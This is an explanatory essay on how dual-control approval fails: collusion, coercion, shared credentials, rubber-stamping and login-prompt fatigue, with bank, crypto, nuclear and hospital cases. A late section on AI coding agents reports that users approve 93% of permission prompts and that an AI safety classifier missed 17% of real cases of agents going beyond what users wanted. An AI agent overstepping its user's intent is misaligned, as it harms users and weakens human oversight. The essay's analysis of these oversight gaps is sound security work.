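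Experiments have found the same pressures among strangers. When participants could choose their partners, dishonest ones looked for others who would lie, and honest ones tended to stay with a dishonest partner and share the gains. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) had leaders decide how often to check reports that their subordinates could falsify for money. Subordinates rated leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This happened when the cheating also benefited the leader, but not when it came at the leader's expense. An approver who rarely asks questions may likewise be popular with colleagues, and one who often rejects requests may be disliked.

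Sharing test answers is much less serious than helping with an unauthorized launch, and the officers might well have stopped protecting each other long before that point. But the case shows that s, the share of people who report what they see, can be close to zero in a carefully screened group when the offense looks minor. The cheating also undermined the Air Force's requirement that each team member be able to notice a wrong act, because test scores earned with shared answers are not evidence of that ability.

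### Forcing both people to agree

An attacker can force honest approvers to cooperate by threatening them or their families. On the evening of December 19, 2004, armed men took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast. They held the families and ordered both men to go to work as usual the next day. After the bank closed, the officials helped move cash from the vault to the gang's van. The robbers took about £26.5 million, and the alarm was raised only late that night, after the money had gone.

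The gang took both of the people it needed. Dual control meant that it had to hold two households instead of one, which a well-organized group could do and would find worthwhile for that much money. The two failures were also not independent, since a gang with enough people, weapons and inside information to control one family could probably control another on the same evening.

A coerced approver can also look exactly like a colluding one. Both log in normally, give colleagues plausible explanations and open the door. Prosecutors later accused one of the two officials of being the gang's inside man, but their case collapsed in 2008 and the court acquitted him. If investigators can't easily tell the difference after years of work, a colleague or software is unlikely to do so in real time.

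Cryptocurrency has made this kind of attack attractive against private individuals, since one person can often transfer a large sum within minutes and no bank can reverse the payment. The security company CertiK counted 72 confirmed physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders in 2025, about 75% more than in 2024. Such counts depend on public reports, and victims have reasons to stay quiet, so the true number is probably higher.

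Requiring several keys helps if the victim can't pay alone and the attackers know this before they arrive, but it doesn't remove the threat. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger, cut off one of his fingers, and sent a ransom demand to another co-founder. Attackers facing a quorum may likewise need to hold only one key holder, if the others will approve a payment to save that person's life.

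### Defenses and their costs

Defenses against collusion try to stop people from choosing their partners or building a relationship in which neither will report the other. Rotating approvers partly achieves this. The Munich officials stayed in the same groups for all ten rounds, so a favor in one round could bring a larger bribe in the next. If approvers get a new colleague each month, they have less future profit to protect, and someone is more likely to notice an old fraud. Time away from work has a similar effect, which may be why some fraudsters refuse to take vacations. ACFE reports a median loss of $250,000 in those cases, compared with $104,000 in all cases.

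Rotation can make collusion easier because it introduces a would-be thief to more colleagues. In the calculation at the start of this section, the thief succeeds by asking one person after another. Each new colleague gives the thief another chance if people usually keep quiet about such approaches, but adds to the thief's risk if they usually report them. Rotation also means training more people, and newcomers are less likely to notice when something is wrong.

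Assigning a random approver to each request makes collusion harder. In a team of 20, a corrupt requester with one accomplice has a 1-in-19 chance of drawing that accomplice. This protection disappears if the requester can withdraw the request and draw again, because drawing the accomplice takes 19 attempts on average. The system therefore has to keep the same approver for a resubmitted request, or at least flag repeated withdrawals. Random assignment also causes delays, since the approver may be asleep or busy, and it often picks somebody who knows little about the work.

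An approver from a different reporting line may know less about the work, as with random pairing within one team, but is less likely to share a boss with the requester. This matters because frauds by senior people tend to cause larger losses. ACFE found a median loss of $475,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an ordinary employee did. An approver can more easily refuse an executive who doesn't control their pay and promotion, though at the top of a company every reporting line leads to the same person.

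None of this helps much if nobody reports anything. Leib, who led the review of joint dishonesty, suggests acting on even small deceptions before they spread, and forgiving people who come forward about their own wrongdoing. These suggestions conflict. Strict punishment for a small offense was one reason to keep quiet at Malmstrom, and forgiveness lets some guilty people escape punishment. But a promise of leniency also gives every member of a conspiracy a reason to fear that another will report it, which makes it riskier to propose one in the first place.

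Coercion calls for different measures, such as a duress signal, which is a code, phrase or gesture that appears to comply with an attacker's demand but secretly raises an alarm. For example, an approver might have a second PIN that seems to work normally but alerts a security team. The team then needs a plan and enough time to act on it. In a case like the Northern Bank robbery, the approver would also have to trust that the response would not get the hostages killed, and many people would reasonably decide not to risk it. Staff who rarely practice will also sometimes enter the duress code by mistake, and responders who get many false alarms become slower.

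Approvers are safer if giving in to attackers doesn't get them what they want. A time lock, which delays execution after approval, forces attackers to hold their victims for longer and gives others time to cancel the transaction. It only works if the victims can't lift the delay themselves and the attackers know this. The delay also slows legitimate urgent transactions.

Spreading the approvers across several cities or countries means an attacker needs several teams acting at once. But distant approvers can't see whether a colleague is frightened or has a stranger standing behind them, and must rely on calls and messages that an impostor might fake. Travel and time zones also make it harder to assemble a quorum, so the organization will be tempted to lower the number of approvals it requires.

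Keeping the key holders' identities secret makes them harder to target and takes little effort at first. It protects poorly against insiders, who can often work out who the holders are from calendars, travel and who gets called when something breaks. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether two holders are married, share a manager or live in the same building. An organization can give the names to an independent auditor who can check, but the auditor then becomes another person for an attacker to bribe or threaten.

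## Shared passwords and keys that let one person act as two

Most approval software can't verify who is at the keyboard. It grants a request once it receives approvals made with two different credentials, so a thief who holds both doesn't need to bribe or threaten anyone.

The number of approvers a policy requires can be misleading. A better measure is the smallest number of people who could complete the act by any route, which one might call the effective quorum. Suppose that three of five directors must approve a transfer, and that one director keeps a backup copy of another director's key on her laptop. She needs only one more director, so the effective quorum is two. If an IT administrator who isn't a director can reset any director's login and use it, the effective quorum is one.

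### Ways to hold two credentials

People usually share passwords for convenience. For example, a checker goes on leave while customers are waiting, so she gives the maker her password. The payments are honest and nobody complains. But the maker can keep using the password until she changes it, and the log will show her approving everything he does with it. If money later goes missing, each of them can blame the other.

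A smart card should stop one person from acting as two, because its chip holds a secret that is hard to copy and the owner has to enter a PIN. But if the owner leaves the unlocked card in its reader, anyone at that computer can approve requests as the owner. After thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, in February 2016, a police investigator told Reuters that staff had left the token protecting the bank's payment messages plugged into a server for months, instead of locking it away each evening as required. Investigators suspected a similar habit at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates until hackers broke in.

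Many engineers have two accounts for good reasons, such as an ordinary one for email and a privileged one for repairs. Some also control a service account, which a program uses to log in. If the software checks only that the requester and approver have different account names, one engineer can be both. Less obviously, an engineer can add something to a colleague's pending request and then approve it. The system still lists the colleague as the requester, so it accepts the approval even though nobody else has checked the addition.

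An administrator who can appoint approvers can get around the approval rule without anybody's password, as in Anderson's example of the two fictitious users. People who can lower M, the number of approvals required, or replace the program that counts approvals can do the same. They are seldom on the list of approvers, so an audit of that list will miss them.

In cryptocurrency, the usual shortcut is to keep several keys on one machine so that payments can go out at night without waking anyone. Anyone who breaks into that machine gets all the keys on it. Separate machines don't help much if the same company runs them. On the Ronin network, one company ran the machines that held four of the nine keys.

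### The fraud at Punjab National Bank

In February 2018, India's Punjab National Bank disclosed about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions at a single Mumbai branch, and later raised the figure to more than $2 billion. The bank said the money went to companies connected with Nirav Modi, a celebrity jeweler, and his uncle Mehul Choksi.

The fraud used letters of undertaking, a kind of bank guarantee. An Indian importer who needed dollars could borrow them cheaply from another bank's overseas branch if PNB promised to repay the loan. PNB was supposed to make this promise only if the importer had an approved credit limit or a cash deposit as security. According to the bank's complaint to the police, Modi's companies had neither. Money borrowed against new letters repaid the earlier loans, so the overseas lenders had no reason to complain. The government later told parliament that the branch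 had issued Modi's companies their first fraudulent letter in March 2011 and more than 1,200 others over the next six years.

PNB sent the letters through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Each message needed a maker to enter it, a checker to compare it with the paperwork and an authorizer to release it. The lender could confirm that a message came from PNB, but not how many people there had seen it.

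Investigators allege that the main insider was Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager in the branch's foreign exchange department from 2010 until he retired in May 2017. Indian news outlets, relying largely on unnamed officials at the Central Bureau of Investigation (India's federal investigative police), reported that Shetty had used colleagues' SWIFT passwords and had given passwords to Modi's staff, who logged in themselves. If so, one person, possibly someone from outside the bank, could have acted as maker, checker and authorizer. The police also charged other PNB employees, so it is unclear how much of the fraud depended on shared passwords and how much on ordinary collusion.

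Shared passwords alone would probably not have hidden the fraud for six years. PNB's SWIFT system had no link to its core banking system, the software that keeps the ledger, so staff had to enter each guarantee in both systems separately. According to the bank, the people behind the fraud sent the SWIFT message but left out the ledger entry. PNB then owed money that did not appear in its books. Double-entry bookkeeping could not reveal the debt because both halves of the entry were missing, so the totals still balanced.

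Reconciliation, or comparing two records that should agree, would have exposed the fraud. Someone outside the department could have checked each day's outgoing SWIFT messages against the ledger. The borrowed dollars also passed through PNB's accounts at foreign banks, so checking those banks' statements could have revealed it too. Reuters reported in 2018 that PNB's internal investigation had found failings by 54 employees, from clerks and auditors to the heads of regional offices.

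The fraud came to light after Shetty retired. In January 2018, Modi's companies asked for new letters, and the official now handling such requests wanted cash security for the full amount. The companies replied that they had never had to provide it before. The bank checked its ledger and found no record of the earlier letters. Moving Shetty to another job in 2012 or 2013 might have exposed the fraud while it was much smaller.

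Regulators and courts have not established everything the police allege. India's central bank blamed delinquent employees and failed internal controls, and said it had warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016. It then gave banks until the end of April 2018 to connect SWIFT to their ledgers. In 2019 it fined PNB 20 million rupees (about $290,000) for breaking its rules on SWIFT, but the fine did not establish who had used whose password.

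A London judge ruled in February 2021 that Modi had a case to answer and that Britain could extradite him. The High Court dismissed his appeal in November 2022, but in late 2025 he was trying to reopen the appeal. Belgian police arrested Choksi in April 2025, and Belgium's highest court rejected his appeal against extradition that December. Both men deny wrongdoing, and by the end of 2025 no court had convicted either of them of the fraud.

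### Société Générale and Harmony

People can also overestimate the role of stolen passwords in a fraud. The French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 when it closed huge positions that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had built up without permission. The bank first said that he had used other employees' access codes to cancel trades. Its internal investigation, published that May, put more emphasis on fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones. Kerviel chose types of trade that the bank would not try to confirm for some time, and canceled them before it did. When controllers asked questions, he sent them forged emails. French courts convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data into the bank's computers. The main weakness was that the controllers relied on evidence from the trader they were checking, which better password protection would not have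 fixed.

In June 2022, a thief stole about $100 million from the Horizon bridge, run by the blockchain company Harmony. The bridge held coins on one blockchain and issued equivalents on another, and any two of five keys could release the coins. Harmony said that it had encrypted the keys twice and that no single machine could read more than one of them, but the attacker still decrypted enough keys to sign.

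Harmony then raised the requirement to four of five. If each key had an independent 5% chance of theft, this would cut the chance of capture from 2.3% to 0.003%, while raising the chance of lockout from 0.003% to 2.3%. But the theft was evidence that the keys were not independent, since an intruder who can decrypt two keys held by one company may well be able to decrypt four.

### The Binance theft

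On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the previous record, set in 2025 when signers at another exchange, Bybit, approved a false request. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

The money came from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so an exchange can pay customers quickly. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), Binance protected them with multi-party computation, a way to do threshold signing.

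The attack began in June, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which summarizes the initial report Binance published on November 3. An engineer who worked on the wallets was trying to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

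In September, the attackers offered another engineer a fake job. The engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware onto a work computer. On October 20, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. On one of them, they found permission to deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the attackers finally used one wallet engineer's computer, with credentials stolen from the other, to run a script that started the theft.

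In its first statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, Binance said it had found no evidence of a leaked private key. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, studied the transactions and reached a compatible conclusion. On Ethereum, the attackers had used a delegation, which lets a program act for an account. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* explains that phishing could have caused this if it had happened alone. But Binance wallets on nine other blockchains sent the attackers money through ordinary signed transfers.

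These wallets used different key types and signing schemes, yet TRM found that they all "produced valid signatures for the attacker within about half an hour", according to Live Trading News' *Binance*. Stealing that many unrelated keys would be much harder than getting control of one system that could use them all. TRM therefore thinks the attackers could make Binance's signing system sign whatever they chose. TRM inferred this from outside the company, but it fits Binance's own account of attackers reaching the signing infrastructure.

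If TRM is right, the parties holding parts of the keys did their job when they received an instruction from the usual source and signed it together. Splitting a key protects it from a thief who steals one part, but if every signer obeys the same source of instructions, a thief who controls that source can get all the signatures.

Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attacker "did not simply use one engineer's permissions", according to Eastern Eye's *Binance hit by reported £4.7bn crypto hack as North Korean hackers suspected*. That is consistent with the later account, in which the attackers went through several engineers' computers, using each to help reach the next. But needing several break-ins doesn't mean the attackers needed several approvals, and that account doesn't mention any of these engineers reviewing another's request.

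The split keys did slow Binance's own response. The Ethereum delegation was recorded on the blockchain, so it stayed in force after Binance suspended withdrawals, and the company had no single key that could cancel it immediately. Mynavi News reports that Binance revoked it through a special procedure at 00:10 UTC on October 30, about four hours after the theft began. Most of the money had left in about the first 20 minutes. Binance said that it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

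Binance's initial report did not specify which function of the AI tool the attackers had abused. Press accounts of the report also leave unclear whether deploying a container required a second person's approval and what limits, if any, the signing system applied. Almost everything known about the inside of the company comes from Binance, which has an interest in describing the attack as sophisticated. By late November, it had hired the outside firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026).

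### Tying approvals to people

A system can confirm that two different people approved something only if each credential works for just one person. A hardware security key comes fairly close. When its owner logs in, the server sends a random number, and a chip in the key signs it after the owner touches the device and enters a PIN. The secret used for signing never leaves the chip, so the owner can't read it out to a colleague. The owner can still lend out the key and PIN, but can't use the key in the meantime. A similar chip in a laptop can make a login work only from that computer.

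Device binding of this kind would have stopped the Binance attackers from using one engineer's credentials on the other's computer. But they controlled both computers and could perhaps have gone back to the first engineer's computer to use them. Malware can also wait for the owner to log in and then act through the open session. Requiring the owner to touch the key for every approval makes this harder, though the owner may touch it without knowing what the malware has requested. A separate device used only for approvals is safer still, since the approver never opens email or runs downloaded code on it, but it costs money and people tend to dislike carrying it.

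None of this removes the reasons people share credentials. Staff at a branch with only one checker will be tempted to share the checker's login the first time the checker is ill. Giving a deputy separate credentials in advance avoids this with little effort, provided the deputy knows the work well enough to check it.

To prevent self-approval, the system has to compare people and not just account names, so it needs a register that links every account, including service accounts, to a human owner. It should refuse approval from anyone who wrote part of the request, and cancel earlier approvals if anyone changes the request afterward. It should also require a quorum to change the register, the number of approvals required or the approval software. Otherwise an administrator can quietly remove these checks. A time lock on such changes gives the existing approvers a chance to object. A small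 company where only one person understands the system could at least have an outside firm receive a notice of every change, though a notice alone doesn't block anything.

### Limits inside the signer

An attacker may get past every approver, so whatever signs requests should reject some of them regardless of who sends them. A hardware security module, or each machine that holds a key share, can limit the amount, destination and type of operation. These limits apply even to requests that bypass the usual process. According to Mynavi News, the Binance attackers' transactions did not go through the normal withdrawal process, so any checks that existed only there could not have stopped them.

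If the signers had allowed no more than, say, $50 million to leave Binance's hot wallets in any hour, the loss would have been at most $200 million, because the unauthorized transfers continued for just under four hours. But customers may want to withdraw far more than that on a busy day, and long delays could start a panic. An exchange that sets a higher limit to avoid those delays risks losing more in a theft.

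A cap on payments would not have been enough on Ethereum, because the attackers gained control of the wallet by having it sign a delegation, which moves no money. The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) explains that they had it sign 50 delegations in advance so that one would still be valid when they needed it. A wallet that mostly pays customers should rarely need to sign a delegation, so a signer that allowed only a short list of operations could have refused the first one and raised an alarm.

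These limits are useful only if an attacker can't rewrite them. If the engineers who can deploy software to the signer can also change its rules, anyone who takes over their accounts can remove the limits first. The signers also need separate information. If they all look up withdrawals in the same database, a thief who alters that database can fool them all. One signer could check the customer's original request while another checks their balance in a ledger that a different team runs. This would be slower, and the two systems would sometimes disagree about honest payments.

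### Independent reconciliation

Whoever does the reconciliation should get the record of what happened directly from its source, not from the team that acted. Since late 2016, SWIFT has offered banks a daily summary of their own messages through a separate channel, because thieves who control a bank's terminals may alter the records there. If PNB had reconciled its records this way in 2011, it could have caught the first fraudulent letter within a day or so, long before the loan came due.

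A daily check would have been too slow for Binance. The Straits Times reports that it received an internal alert about large transfers and began to investigate, but the attackers were moving money in minutes. For payments that fast, a program would have to compare each transfer with the ledger and be able to stop the signers automatically. It would sometimes stop legitimate payments too, and would need to run on systems that the people who operate the signers cannot change.

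## Rubber-stamping and approval fatigue

An honest approver who doesn't share a login can still approve a bad request without examining it. This is rubber-stamping, and it has at least three causes. The approver may trust that somebody else has already checked. There may be so many requests that each gets less scrutiny (approval fatigue). Or bad requests may be so rare that looking for them seems pointless. These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies. For example, a second approver who shares the workload reduces the number of requests each person handles, but may make both more likely to assume that the other has checked.

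### Six warheads from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007, a US Air Force B-52 bomber flew about 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under its left wing. The crew did not know the warheads were there. Nobody missed them for more than 36 hours, according to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the flight.

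The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after replacing their warheads with dummies. The missiles traveled in sixes, each set on a frame under the wing called a pylon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistaken shipment of nuclear warheads to a change of plan. Staff at Minot swapped one of the two scheduled pylons for another whose missiles had parts closer to expiry. They updated the movement plan but not the documents crews used for daily work, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had prepared the replacement pylon for the flight, so its warheads were still in place.

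Several people then had a chance to catch the error. The table draws on the Defense Science Board's account, the hearing record and Baker's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* (2007).

| Who | What the procedure required | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage crew | Verify every missile in the building before any other work began | Did not check properly |
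| Deputy maintenance chief | Report any discrepancy | Noticed that the pylon was not the planned one, but did not report it |
| Towing crew | Verify the payloads | Did not check |
| Munitions control office | Verify the pylon's status before allowing the move | Did not check |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Accepted them without checking |
| B-52 navigator | Check every missile on both pylons | Checked only the right-hand pylon, which held dummies |
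| Aircraft commander | Confirm that the crew had checked each missile, and log it | Did neither |
| Towing crew at Barksdale | Verify the payloads | Checked, and found the warheads |

At Minot, four groups should have checked the payloads, but their failures were not independent, because everybody believed the missiles carried dummy warheads. If the failures had been independent and each group had missed a live warhead 5% of the time, all four would have missed it about once in 160,000 loads. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) concluded that each person had assumed a mundane task needed no special effort. Each handover probably also made the next crew more confident.

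These checks had been getting weaker for years. The storage crew's check should have taken about 45 minutes, but the Defense Science Board found that crews routinely hitched up the trailer while the check was still under way. Live and dummy missiles look the same from the outside, and Minot kept both in one building. The base had once marked the dummies with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover with serial numbers for bomber weapons. Some crew members told investigators they did not think "verify" meant they had to look.

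The investigators also disagree about what the rules required of the crew chief. Spencer and colleagues say that no technical order required him to check the missiles on a flight that everyone expected to be nonnuclear. The Defense Science Board says that one checklist applied whatever the missiles carried. The crew chief's signature provided little protection because, according to Spencer and colleagues, Minot let someone with no training in nuclear weapons sign for the load, whereas Barksdale used someone who had that training.

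According to Spencer and colleagues, the navigator looked at only one missile. Choosing one of the 12 at random would have given him a 50% chance of finding a warhead. Checking one missile on each pylon would have revealed the error, since all six on the left were live.

The staff at Barksdale also expected dummies, and the bomber sat unguarded on the tarmac for nine hours. But when the towing crew came for the missiles, they looked through the window in each one, as their checklist required. Following the procedure was therefore enough to catch the mistake, even for people who had no reason to suspect one.

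Air Force generals told the Senate that about 25 people had failed to carry out some duty. Minot had usually received favorable inspection reports, but the Air Force scheduled some nuclear inspections up to 18 months ahead, and many units put forward their best people for them. *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that after the flight, the Air Force banned storing nuclear and conventional weapons in the same building. That makes a mix-up between the two less likely even if a crew fails to check.

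### Missile crews in 2008 and 2013

On July 12, 2008, three officers from a Minuteman missile crew at Minot fell asleep in a rest area above a launch center while responsible for devices that held launch codes. CBS News' *Air Force Crew Dozes Off With Launch Codes* reports that they were waiting to return to base and that the fourth member of the crew was in another room. Having three people watch the devices made little difference, probably because whatever had tired one of them had also tired the others.

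The codes were already out of date, the containers stayed locked, and armed guards controlled access to the site. The locks and guards did not depend on the crew staying awake. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, crew members reported the lapse themselves. The Air Force reprimanded the three officers, withheld part of their pay, and later discharged them.

In April 2013, the same wing removed 17 of its 150 launch officers from duty. Burns (2013), in *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers*, reports that the wing had earned the equivalent of a D for its launch skills in an inspection the month before. In an internal email, Lieutenant Colonel Jay Folds, deputy commander of the group that ran the launch crews, accused them of accepting violations of weapons safety rules "all in the name of not inconveniencing yourselves". He also described a reluctance to challenge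 or report colleagues. The Air Force said the lapses had never put the nuclear force at risk.

Folds also complained that crews questioned orders from superiors without good reason. A commander may want officers to challenge each other and obey everyone above them, but the two demands are hard to separate when a senior officer makes a mistake. An officer who gets into trouble for one unwelcome question may well question everyone less.

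### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide better data on what a second checker adds, because researchers can watch thousands of ordinary checks. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer alone before the two compare results. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as a calculated dose.

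For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses two nurses had checked compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses performed an independent check for only 36 of these (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. An audit of signatures would have suggested that nearly everyone followed the rule.

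These required checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study can't rule out a useful benefit from primed checks, and it included too few independent checks (36) to measure their effect. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

The results were better when the hospital left the decision to nurses. They chose to double-check about 26% of the remaining 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to be worried. But nurses who choose to double-check may be more careful in general, so the double-check may not have caused the difference.

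Simulations give some idea of how checks fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but missed the error. In the other 15, the check did not cover the error. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid handling, completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

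*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks or do them improperly. Common reasons were interruptions, time pressure, a low sense of risk and the lack of a second nurse. The review also cites work suggesting that two checkers may each leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Evidence that double-checking prevents harm is weak overall. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only three good-quality studies among the 13 it covered, and only one of those three showed a significant association with fewer errors.

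Nurses check for accidental errors, but an approver at a bank may be checking the work of someone trying to hide a theft. A primed check is likely to do even worse there, because the person who provides the answer may be the thief.

### When bad requests are rare

Even an approver who examines each request independently may start to miss bad ones if they are very rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage, and varied only how often a tool was present.

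| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, the volunteers stopped searching a picture in less time than they usually needed to find a tool. In a 2007 follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people had become less willing to report a target, though they could still tell one from clutter just as well.

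This is a reasonable way to respond to most requests, which makes it hard to correct. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, and that something looks wrong with 90% of bad requests and 5% of good ones. A request that looks wrong then has a probability of being bad of:

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

The approver would have to stop about 56 honest colleagues for each bad request caught. Those colleagues would complain about the delays, and the approver might go years without seeing any benefit. Most people in that position would start to ignore their doubts.

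Searchers may have missed some of the tools because of slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people get so used to answering "no" that they press the button before they can stop themselves. Letting them correct their last answer removed most of the effect of rarity. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching more realistic luggage still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. A short delay during which approvers can cancel would help with slips, but not with problems they never noticed.

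In the 2007 follow-up, several other attempts to make people more willing to report targets failed. But brief training sessions with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the improvement lasted into later periods when targets were rare. This is one argument for seeded test requests, which give approvers some bad requests to find.

Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cases of breast cancer into the normal work of radiologists at a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Judging a written request is a different task from searching an image, so these figures don't apply directly to approvals. But bad requests are probably much rarer than one in a hundred in most organizations.

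### When there are too many requests

Suppose an approver has 30 minutes for 60 requests, and a proper check takes five minutes. The approver can check six requests and has to approve the other 54 on trust or make them wait. If the approver approves them on trust, a bad request that looks ordinary has a 90% chance of getting through without a proper check. If the number of requests doubles and the approver gets no more time, this rises to 95%.

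Doctors face a similar problem when software interrupts them with reminders and warnings. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Repeating the same reminders also lowered acceptance. The number of patients mattered less, so irrelevant interruptions may do more harm than being busy.

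AI tools have increased the number of requests in software development. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it goes into the shared code. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported that developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. These figures come from a vendor and don't prove that AI caused these increases. Review time may have risen because changes waited longer in a queue, not because anyone read them more closely.

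AI coding agents also often ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of these requests. The only human involved is the one who gave the agent its task and wants it finished, so this isn't a full two-person rule.

The 93% figure doesn't show how well those users were checking. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a careful user might refuse all 10, along with 60 harmless but unnecessary commands. A user who refused 70 prompts at random would stop fewer than one of the dangerous ones on average. Both would have an approval rate of 93%. To know whether its approvers are paying attention, an organization has to measure how many bad requests they refuse. The time they spend on each request is easier to record and can at least reveal approvals that were too fast for anyone to have read the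 request.

### Remedies for each cause

Removing requests that don't need a human decision gives the approver fewer to review and makes bad ones less rare among them. If software can safely approve 50 of the 60 requests in the earlier example, the approver has three minutes for each of the other 10. If one request in 600 is bad and the software never approves a bad one, one in 100 of the requests that reach the approver will be bad.

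The safest way to reduce the number of approval requests is to limit what a command can access, because nobody has to judge whether a command is safe if it can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic said in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses it can reach, had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

Using software to judge each request is riskier. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second AI model decides whether many of Claude Code's actions can go ahead. In Anthropic's tests, this system blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That may still be better than a tired person who approves almost everything, but the miss rate is too high for actions that can't be reversed.

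Insiders may also learn which requests the software approves automatically. If an organization checked a random 5% of those requests afterward, it would have a 64% chance of catching someone who makes 20 bad ones, but only a 5% chance of catching someone who makes one. Random checks therefore work reasonably well against repeated small thefts but poorly against a single large one.

For the requests that remain, a better display can save the approver time by flagging, for example, a new payee or an amount four times the usual one. But approvers may come to look only at what the software highlights.

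Many organizations ask approvers to write a reason for their decision. This slows them down, which may be useful, but busy people soon start pasting the same sentence each time. Approvers find it harder to answer without thinking when they must give a fact they can learn only by looking, such as the serial number on a warhead.

The fact also has to come from a reliable source. At Minot, the crew needed to look inside the missiles. Comparing the pylon with the crew's daily work document would have shown a match, because the document still listed the pylon with the warheads.

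The best argument for independent checks is that the second person doesn't rely on the first person's work. A second nurse can calculate the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's answer. A bank's checker can type in the account number from the invoice without seeing what the maker entered, and the software can then compare the two entries. Both people may still make the same mistake if the prescription or invoice is wrong.

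Independent checks take time, and there is little direct evidence about how many more errors they catch. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving required checks for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and working conditions to do them properly. For approvals, the organization has to decide in advance which requests are high-risk, because a thief allowed to choose would describe the request as routine.

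Limiting how many requests one person may approve in an hour would give approvers time for these checks. Some requests would wait, and people would complain, but managers could see that they needed more approvers or fewer requests. Without a limit, approvers are likely to keep up by checking less, and the approval log will look the same as before.

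## Repeated login prompts and impersonation of staff

An attacker can get into an approver's account without breaking the approval software. The approver may accept a login that the attacker started, or the help desk may reset the account for a caller pretending to be the approver. Once the attacker has logged in, the software counts the attacker's decisions as the approver's.

### What a login prompt leaves out

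Many companies use push-based login approval. When someone enters an employee's password, the login service sends a prompt to that employee's phone, and the employee taps "approve" or "deny". This should stop a thief who has only the password.

The simplest login prompts show little more than the name of the service, so employees can judge them only by remembering whether they have just tried to log in. This is hard because their own devices sometimes trigger new prompts without warning, and a prompt that a thief triggers at nine in the morning looks the same as a genuine one. The thief can also keep trying. If an employee had a 2% chance of approving each prompt by mistake, 20 prompts would give the thief a 33% chance of getting in.

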